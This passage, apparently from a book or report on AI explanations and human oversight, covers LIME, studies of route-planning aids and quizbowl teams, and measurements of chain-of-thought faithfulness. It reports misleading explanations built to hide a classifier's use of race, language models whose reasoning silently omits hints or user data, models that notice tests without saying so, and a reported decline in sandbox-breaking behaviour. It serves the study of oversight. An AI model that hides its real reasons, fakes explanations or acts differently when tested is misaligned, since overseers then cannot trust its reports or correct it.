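Here f is the classifier, and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g matches f near x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME chooses the g with the smallest total, so it trades accuracy against simplicity. When g is a weighted sum, the mismatch is

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

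where z is an altered copy and z′ records which parts it kept. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, at a rate set by σ. For text, Ω simply forbids explanations of more than a chosen number of words.

If LIME were applied to the aid that relies on the season, it would remove the fog from some copies of the input and the season from others. Only removing the season would change the aid's output, so LIME would give the fog a weight near zero.

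But LIME can give weight only to the parts it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". A list of patches can't explain that label, because no particular patch is responsible for it. A weighted sum will also fit badly if the classifier behaves in a complicated way even close to x, although LIME can report how bad the fit is. In a test on classifiers limited to ten features per case so that the right answer was known, LIME identified more than 90% of the features that mattered.

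Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people could use such explanations to spot its flaw. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

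They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten of the 27 students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches behind each prediction, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the background.

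The loss of trust was justified, and most students could now give the right reason for it. But all of them judged the same bad classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether their judgement improved or they just became more inclined to distrust any classifier. The students also saw the same ten pictures a second time, which may have helped some of them notice the snow.

### Explanations that fit the decisions and still mislead

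Someone who wanted to hide the system's reliance on snow could look for a different explanation that fitted the same decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that such an explanation can mislead people who know the subject. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a program should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or reoffend on bail. Race and gender were the facts that most students wanted to exclude, and the ones they most wanted to include were earlier jail time and earlier failures to appear in court.

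The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. They also wrote three explanations of it as if-then rules. Of the original students, 41 saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the classifier's predictions | Students who would trust it |
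|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so one answer could move a percentage by about ten points. That is much too little to explain the gap between 9.1% and 88%. The students had also been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

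The misleading rules could match the classifier so closely because facts about people are correlated, so a combination of permitted facts can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can in principle be perfect. In their proof, the classifier and the explanation use different quantities, but these are always equal, so the explanation matches the classifier in every case that occurs. The same could happen with the aid that learned from the log if every winter morning were foggy and every summer morning clear. The explanation "It goes by fog" would then fit all 100 crossings and still be false.

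An explanation's agreement with a system's past decisions is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful. Cases where fog and season don't coincide as they usually do are more informative, and if the log has none, someone has to construct them. It may also help to let people ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of the remaining students explore the bail classifier by asking, for example, how it treated defendants of different races, and only one then trusted it.

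### When a language model states its own reasons

A language model can write its own explanation, and many models produce a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. This reasoning may not accurately record how the model reached its decision. Researchers usually check this by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint such as an expert's supposed opinion, and looking at the cases where the answer changed. If the reasoning in those cases never mentions the hint, it left out something that affected the answer.

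*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so readers could not take detail as a sign of faithfulness.

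Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1 again, on 498 multiple-choice questions with the same six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model's reasoning acknowledged it 39.7% of the time and the best model's 89.9%. How often models acknowledged a hint also varied with the kind of hint. When the user's supposed opinion changed their answer, they acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time.

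These rates depend on what researchers count as acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though answers may also omit hints because they are short. Either way, a person who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

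*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant measurements for contextual explanations. The hints in its experiments are facts about the user, such as a political leaning. The model received this information either in the user's message or from a tool, as an assistant does when it looks through someone's email. The information could be a plain summary ("this user is conservative") or raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

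Gema and colleagues counted how often an answer followed the person's preference even though the reasoning contained no decision to tailor it. They excluded cases where the model took a firm position even without the hint. In all 15 models they tested, this silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the information came from a tool. It was also more common with raw material than with summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons. So the reasoning was least complete when the model had picked up the context itself, which is also when the person is least likely to realise that the model has it.

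One simple remedy was to instruct the models to attribute every piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often tailored their answers to information in messages without saying so. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Given both the answer and the reasoning, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the reasoning added at most 0.02 to its score.

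Models also give unfaithful explanations without planted hints, which are artificial and change fewer answers in better models, leaving fewer cases to examine. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary benchmark questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better than others, though not perfectly.

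### Whether explanations help to predict the system

Another test is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the system will do next. If a model answers that eagles can fly and gives as its reason that all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested models this way and found that such expectations were often wrong. An explanation's plausibility did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers.

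Newer models do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the first model's judgement on a similar case, with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

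For instance, if predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. In the study, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors, depending on the model. The average was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for diabetes, at 43%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car had to either go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the equal numbers and a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

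Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes were nearly as useful. For the Claude 4.5 models, for example, they removed 28.0% of the errors, compared with 30.2% for the models' own explanations. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But an outsider could have supplied the reasons that produced roughly nine tenths of the benefit. If a model usually decides for sensible reasons, an outsider can usually guess them.

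Guesses of that kind are least useful when a model does something odd, and Karvonen and colleagues deliberately collected odd behaviour, such as Gemma's mistake with the random numbers. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI system predict which changes to a prompt would change the behaviour. Explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their specific claims were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that models trained to predict their own behaviour had privileged self-knowledge, since a different model trained on the same data did just as well.

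Most of these predictors were AI systems, and people may use explanations differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested people as well as models on the task, and Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive.

AI companies publish too little for outsiders to compare their current models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes three ways for a chain of thought to be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then construct reasons for it. It may need to write the passage to reach the answer, but get there through internal computation that the words do not reflect. Or its choice of words may encode information that a reader cannot see. Tests with planted hints can detect only the first. To find the second, researchers have to alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether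 the answer suffers, and to find the third they have to reword it. As of November 2026, no leading developer had reported a full set of such tests. OpenAI reported in September that its GPT-6 Astra was substantially better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. That ability would make deliberate concealment easier, though it doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful.

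### From good reasons to good decisions

A faithful explanation may show that a system used a sensible feature and still got the answer wrong. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to an image classifier that had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one, the explanation highlighted the fretboard. They say this increases trust in the classifier despite the mistake, because it shows that the classifier was not behaving unreasonably. That may be fair as a judgement of the classifier in general, but both kinds of guitar have a fretboard, so the explanation gives no reason to believe this particular answer. Someone who trusted the classifier more because of it would be more likely to accept a mistake.

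Fog can be like the fretboard. It is relevant to any choice of route, but it favours the western route only if it would delay the boat more than that route's extra 12 miles would. A dispatcher can agree that fog matters without having compared the two delays.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations can reveal how well a system will do on new material. They trained a classifier to distinguish online discussion posts about Christianity from those about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

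A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of those words, did worse on the held-back posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both versions side by side, and most could identify the one that would do better in the real world. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-back posts would have picked the other version. This experiment is stronger evidence that explanations can improve people's judgement than the one with wolves and huskies, because it compared a better system with a worse one.

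But the cleaned-up version still scored almost 20 points lower on web pages than on posts. Removing bad reasons helped its performance carry over, but it was still far from reliable on the web pages. The crowd workers learned which of two classifiers to prefer, which is easier than learning how far to trust either.

With language models, there is a further reason to doubt that good explanations imply competence. Teachers can infer that a student understands a concept from correct answers to a few well-chosen questions, because people who can answer them rarely misunderstand the concept in some other way. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference fails for language models, which they found could answer such questions correctly without understanding the concept. For example, a model might define a rhyme scheme correctly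 and then write a poem that doesn't follow it. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that researchers need to reconsider what many benchmarks measure.

This finding is about models from 2025 or earlier and does not limit what later ones can do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed, largely on its own, a calculation about black holes that had proved too laborious for physicists in 2003, which takes more than reciting definitions. The warning about evidence still applies to newer models. Gemma could work out the range of random numbers when the inputs were called "a" and "b", but usually failed when they were called "max" and "min". Someone who had seen only the first version would have overestimated it. An aid that talks sensibly about fog may still choose routes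 badly in it, so the dispatcher needs its results over many foggy mornings that differ in other ways.

### Whether the system wants what the person wants

An aid could meet all of these tests and still be optimized for a goal that the dispatcher doesn't share. The aid described earlier is optimized for the earliest arrival. She may care more about the crew's safety, but a faithful and relevant message about fog slowing the boat wouldn't alert her to rocks on the western route.

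Evidence about a language model's aims comes largely from its behaviour in tests, which is a weaker guide to its behaviour elsewhere if the model detects that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic had already found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, sometimes detected tests without mentioning this in its output.

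## Experiments with operators who can see what the machine took into account

A dispatcher can have an accurate explanation of how the planning aid reached its decision and still miss a mistake in that decision. Suppose the display lists every condition the aid used, and fog is not on the list. Her own map shows fog on the eastern route, so she has the information she needs to overrule the aid, but she will notice the mistake only if she compares the list with the map.

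Researchers have built simulations in which operators can make this kind of comparison. Most of the simulations are military, and most of the operators are students. The displays usually follow the SAT model, adding the system's reasons and then its predictions to a bare recommendation.

### Choosing between two plans

Some of the most encouraging results come from tasks in which one person directs several unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave participants a software aid that proposed two plans for each mission and recommended one, though not always the better one. Each participant worked with three displays. The simplest showed basic information about the plans, the second added the aid's reasons, and the third also showed predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

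Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, whose research programme included this experiment, report that participants were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had the fullest display. With it, they took no longer to decide, reported no more workload, and trusted the aid more.

The fullest display added both predictions and uncertainty, so the experiment couldn't show which of them helped. Stowers and colleagues repeated it with the two separated. All of their displays gave reasons, two also gave predictions, and one of those two added uncertainty, for example about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and trust rose again, but this time people took longer to decide when they had more to read. This may be because Stowers and colleagues had moved much of the information from the map to a separate panel below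 it.

Showing uncertainty made no such difference in experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated supply-carrying robot mentioned earlier. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot through its display. When the display gave predictions as well as reasons, they trusted the robot more than when it gave reasons alone, and they were better at answering questions about why it was acting as it was and what it would do next. Adding uncertainty improved neither their answers nor their trust. The results show that understanding and trust can rise together, but because the robot gave no advice to accept or refuse, they don't show whether people would have stepped in at the right moments.

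### Fog, and the age of a report

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the closest test of a contextual explanation, the convoy simulations with the "Dense Fog ahead" message. Each participant supervised three vehicles on a planned route through a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and messages from a commander stated whether a hazard was real or had cleared. As the convoy approached a hazard, software called RoboLeader recommended a detour. It made 18 recommendations over three missions, six of which participants should have refused. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions, so they had little attention to spare.

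In the first experiment, 60 participants had information only about the planned route, though the researchers told them that the detours were at least as safe. Twenty saw each recommendation without a reason, 20 also saw the reason, and 20 saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the report behind it. In the second experiment, 60 new participants also had information about hazards on the detour. For those who saw reasons, the explanation now covered the hazards on both routes and how heavily each had counted in the recommendation.

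| Information about | Display | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route only | No reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Planned route only | Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Planned route only | Reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Both routes | No reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Both routes | Reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
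| Both routes | Reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Wright and colleagues reported the average counts. The values of sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) follow from those averages, so they are only approximate.

In the first experiment, showing participants the reason for a recommendation reduced over-reliance. Participants who saw no reason accepted 54% of the wrong recommendations, while those who saw one, such as "Dense Fog ahead", accepted 19%. Those who saw a reason also rejected slightly more of the correct recommendations, but the difference was well within chance. Sensitivity, which measures how well participants told right advice from wrong, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2.

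Participants could have learned everything the reason contained about the hazards from the map and the commander, so it probably helped by showing them what to check. Each mission included a dozen updates from the commander, mixed with messages meant for other units, and only two of the updates meant that the participant should overrule RoboLeader. A participant who saw "Dense Fog ahead" could immediately check whether the fog had cleared, while one who saw only "change of route recommended" first had to work out which hazard had prompted it.

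Adding the age of the report undid most of this benefit. Participants accepted 44% of the wrong recommendations when they saw both the reason and the age, compared with 19% when they saw only the reason and 54% when they saw no reason. This is odd, because an old report is a good reason to doubt a recommendation. Wright and colleagues had expected the extra information to overload people, but the workload ratings give little support for that, since participants who saw the age reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason.

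More likely, participants didn't know what to do with the age. The researchers had told them that it referred to when RoboLeader received its information, but not how it should affect their decisions, such as whether a four-hour-old report of fog still justified a detour. Wright and colleagues think that people who were unsure deferred to the software. These participants also answered questions about their surroundings better than those who saw only the reason, and the researchers suspect that they were paying more attention to their other tasks and less to the route. Each group had only 20 people, who varied widely, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In the second experiment, participants who saw the age accepted more wrong advice than either of the other two groups, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

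When participants had information about both routes, those given no reason for the recommendations accepted on average only one of the six wrong ones, compared with more than three in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the environment reduces complacency. But these participants also rejected 3.75 of the 12 right recommendations, up from 0.85. Their sensitivity was about the same (1.5 compared with 1.4), while their bias went from a strong tendency to agree to a slight tendency to disagree. So the additional information seems to have made them more willing to overrule RoboLeader without making them much better at judging when to do so.

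Giving reasons made no significant difference in the second experiment. Participants could already compare the two routes, so being told why RoboLeader recommended one may have added little. The task was also harder. Even without a reason to read, participants took about 11 seconds to decide, compared with under 8 in the first experiment, and they made slightly more mistakes overall.

Trust ratings would have been a misleading guide to how well participants caught wrong advice. In the first experiment, participants who saw only the reason were the best at catching it but had the lowest average trust, while those who also saw the age had the highest. People also differed in ways that a display cannot control. In the second experiment, participants who scored low on a complacency questionnaire rejected more wrong advice than high scorers when they saw reasons, and the gap was larger when they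 also saw the age. This is the opposite of the 1993 result described earlier, in which high scorers on an older version of the questionnaire caught more failures.

### A mistake that is visible on the screen

Researchers at the University of Western Australia designed a task in which the display itself shows the aid's mistakes. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students complete 200 missions each. In each mission, the students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and a table gave the importance of each factor as a percentage.

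Conditions such as rain could change these scores. Symbols on a map showed each condition, which score it affected and by how much. A condition mattered only if its symbol lay on a vehicle's path. An aid called the Recommender used the same information to propose one vehicle as Plan A. The student had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B, and then learned which plan was right.

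The Recommender was right in 75% of missions. In half of them, students saw only how much importance it gave each score. In the other half, they saw a fuller display with bar charts of the scores it had calculated for both vehicles. Symbols above each bar showed the conditions it had included, along with the amount it had added or subtracted for each.

Suppose that travel time counts for 80% of the decision. Vehicle 1 would take 10 minutes in good weather, but rain on its path adds 5 minutes, so Vehicle 2 is faster at 13 minutes. If the Recommender misses the rain, it gives Vehicle 1 a time of 10 minutes and proposes it as Plan A. The fuller display then has no rain symbol above Vehicle 1's bar, although the map shows rain on that vehicle's path. In other missions, the symbol is present but the amount is wrong, or the Recommender makes both kinds of mistake.

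Every wrong recommendation in the experiment came from mistakes like these. To stop students from rejecting Plan A whenever they saw any mistake, the researchers put harmless mistakes into 10% of the missions where the advice was right. For example, the Recommender might miss rain that added only one minute to Vehicle 1's journey, so that Vehicle 1 would still be ahead.

Students accepted more of the correct advice with the fuller display. Hit rates rose by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations and sensitivity by 0.3 to 0.4. Students also decided faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the Recommender more. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display showed what was wrong with it.

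This resembles explanation A in the invented example earlier, which raised the hit rate and left over-reliance unchanged. As in that example, bias towards agreeing grew along with sensitivity. The students benefited, since they made more right decisions without accepting more wrong advice. The bars in the fuller display may have helped by sparing them arithmetic, since a student who has to work out all the scores in 25 seconds will sometimes get them wrong and reject a good plan. But the display did not help people catch the aid's errors, which is what one would most want from it.

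### When the aid reports how confident it is

About half of the students in the same experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%. One might expect a low-confidence warning to make people study the bar charts more carefully and find more mistakes.

When the displayed confidence was low, students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and were no better at telling the two apart. They also took longer and found the work more demanding. The fuller display did not change this pattern. High- and low-confidence missions were about equally common, so the two shifts roughly cancelled out, and students who saw confidence did no better overall than those who did not.

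In a 2006 experiment with more hopeful results, McGuirl and Sarter showed pilots how confident an aid was in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots were less prone to accept wrong advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out, the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. When low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, as in the Australian task, rejecting all of it leads to more wrong decisions than accepting all of it.

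### Letting people choose how much to see

People might pay more attention to an explanation they have asked for. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two experiments with the same kind of task, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025). The Recommender was now right in 80% of missions. Each participant completed 50 missions with the simple display, 50 with the fuller one, and 50 in which they could choose between the two.

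The first experiment had 73 participants. Those given a choice picked the fuller display in 39% of missions, and twelve never picked it, although it took no extra time and caused no clutter. They picked it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often when a wrong decision would cost them more money.

Hit rates were 88% with the simple display, 92% with the fuller one and 91% when participants could choose. But correct rejections and sensitivity did not differ significantly, and bias towards agreeing was stronger with the fuller display (−0.48 compared with −0.30). On this evidence, the fuller display mostly made people agree more, which fits explanation B better than explanation A.

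The design may have hidden a benefit. Missions with the two displays appeared in random order, which could have stopped people from developing a routine for reading the bar charts. Participants also had six seconds at the start of each mission to look at the conditions before any advice appeared. The second experiment, with 88 participants, removed this preview and grouped the missions by display. Participants with a choice picked the fuller display 43% of the time, and again having a choice did not make them better at judging the advice.

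The results for the fuller display were less clear. Hit rates and speed improved, but correct rejections again did not. The overall test for differences in sensitivity narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Sensitivity was equal with the two displays among participants who used them in the first 50 missions, but in the last 50 it was 0.6 standard deviations higher with the fuller display. People may need practice before the bar charts help them.

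Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones from their own programme. Across all six, the fuller display led to more hits, higher sensitivity and faster decisions. It also reduced perceived workload and increased both trust and the bias towards agreeing. The rate of correct rejections did not change significantly, so the gain in sensitivity came from accepting more correct advice.

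The pooled result is more reliable than any single experiment, and more credible because it includes the two disappointing ones. But it covers only one task, and most participants were students. The pool did not include an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) on managing several unmanned vehicles. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, greater transparency in that experiment led people to reject wrong advice less often and lowered their sensitivity.

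### Explanations in cars

An automated car often acts without anyone's approval, so an explanation has to prepare the driver for what is about to happen. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) studied such explanations in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Before the car braked, drivers heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers liked this message best. Hearing both led to the safest driving, but also to more negative feelings.

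The timing of an explanation also matters, at least for trust. In *Look who's talking now* (Du et al., 2019), 32 people rode in a simulated automated car that explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, or gave no explanation. In a fourth condition, people could approve or reject an action after hearing the explanation. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. An early explanation could give a driver time to intervene, but trust and preference ratings don't show whether drivers would do so when the car was wrong.

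### Why people miss mistakes they could see

An early technical report from DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, counted only five experiments that had varied how much an autonomous system revealed. By 2023 there were enough experiments for several reviews, including those by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) and Sargent and colleagues (2023). According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, these reviews conclude that greater transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or increasing their perceived workload.

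Studies with experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control, ship navigation and the supervision of automated driving, have generally had similar results. But experts often monitor a system and step in if necessary, which is a different job from accepting or rejecting a series of recommendations. "More accurate use" can also mean only that people accept correct advice more often, as it did in the Australian experiments.

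People could have done much better with the information on the displays in those experiments. In 50 missions with the Recommender right 80% of the time, 10 recommendations are wrong, and all 10 come with a visible mistake. Four of the 40 right recommendations also come with a mistake, but a harmless one. Someone who rejected Plan A whenever the display contained a mistake would catch all 10 wrong recommendations and accept 36 of the 40 right ones, a hit rate of 90%. Participants in the first 2025 experiment had a hit rate of 92% with the fuller display, but their average bias implies that they accepted roughly a quarter to a third of the wrong advice.

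One reason is that checking takes effort and usually finds no error. If the aid is right four times out of five, most checks only confirm its advice. Theories of how people supervise machines predict that operators will look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. People left the fuller display closed in more than half of the missions, which fits this prediction.

People may also rely on the recommendation instead of looking at the evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. The fuller display could even encourage this, because it marks the vehicle that the aid rates better on each score with a green border, and a student can read the three borders in a moment without looking at the map. The borders match the recommendation even when both are wrong, because they come from the same faulty calculation.

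The kind of mistake probably matters as well. To notice that a rain symbol is missing from the chart, a person has to look for each of the map's symbols above the bars. To spot a wrong amount, they have to compare two numbers. Both are harder than reading "Dense Fog ahead" and remembering that the commander has just reported clear air, which may partly explain why RoboLeader's short message helped people reject wrong advice and the bar charts did not.

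Expectations about the aid's reliability also seem to affect how closely people examine its display. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe an experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the Recommender would be. The fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when the Recommender was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people in the latter case did not examine the display closely enough.

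## Which signs of understanding people respond to

Comparing a display with a map takes effort, and people who skip this step still form an impression from the explanation. If the explanation includes fog, the tide and the boat's speed, the dispatcher may conclude that the planning aid understands the crossing and that its recommendation is probably good.

People judge each other in a similar way. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is finicky about grammar, whom you might expect to be good at constructing sentences too, even if you had never asked. The researchers, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, argue that people form beliefs about language models by the same kind of inference. This inference helps people judge advice only if the signs they respond to are more common when the system is right than when it is wrong.

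### What quiz players chose, and which answers were right

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. They ran two tournaments of quizbowl, a competitive trivia game. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents, which entrants in an open competition had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and the players knew them only by nicknames.

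On some questions, an agent could answer without consulting anyone, and teams could mute an agent they distrusted. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. On the other questions, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw each agent's answer with a confidence score and a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. Teams made 1,440 of these decisions.

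With the agents' help, the teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Teams rarely gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one (1.7% of opportunities) or failed to adopt a right answer when their own was wrong (3.9%).

Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of each explanation. Software computed 49 of them, such as length, readability and the presence of quotation marks. GPT-4o rated the other eight on a scale from 1 to 5, including how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. The researchers tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the agent's answer was right and which agent's answer the team would choose.

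Understanding of the question was the best predictor of whether an answer was right, with 76% accuracy. Coherent reasoning had 72% accuracy, and always predicting "right" would have about 59%. But the teams' choices followed other features. Quotation marks predicted them with 70% accuracy, overall similarity to the question with 66%, and the share of words in common with the question with 63%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin between two agents. All three features were weak guides to whether the answer was right.

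Only one feature, whether the explanation cited specific clues from the question as evidence, was among the top predictors of both. It predicted right answers at 74%. Teams also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited clues. In one match, an agent called Magicarp gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while another, System 1, gave a different answer with 80% confidence. One player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched to System 1's answer, which was right.

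That switch was unusual, because players found it hard to reject an answer that an agent had confirmed. In 31 cases, one agent repeated a team's wrong answer while the right one was also available. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these cases (about 65%), compared with about 2% of the other cases where they were wrong and a right answer was available.

Understanding the question doesn't guarantee a right answer either. On a question about which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent correctly explained how to find it but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen, which was right.

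These data are observational, so they cannot show that quotation marks influenced anyone. Players usually chose answers for reasons unrelated to the explanations. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams revised their answers. In about 55% of cases, teams went with the answer the two agents agreed on, and in about a third they used their own knowledge. They relied on an explanation in only 4.4%. If the answers that players recognised came with more quotations, quotation marks would predict their choices without affecting them. The 12% figure has a similar problem, since agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways or had easier questions.

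The ratings are also open to doubt because a language model, GPT-4o, made them. GPT-4o could probably answer some of the questions without the explanations, so it may have rated an explanation as showing more understanding when the answer was right. The 76% would then partly measure GPT-4o's ability to answer trivia questions, which a player reading the same explanation could not use.

### Explanations with nothing in them

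To find out whether a sign affects people, researchers have to vary it deliberately. One way is to give people a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but contains no information. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library copying machine, in which a researcher asked people to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the placebic reason "because I have to make copies".

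Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how empty explanations affect trust in a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but it recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

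| Explanations | Chose the salad | Said they trusted the algorithm | Felt they understood how it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Empty | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Real | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The groups are too small for the difference between eight and six people who felt they understood to be meaningful. The difference from the group that saw no explanations is much larger, but the empty reasons may not account for all of it. The app told people in the placebic group that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. Even with an empty reason, the promise of a better result could have persuaded some of them to choose the salad.

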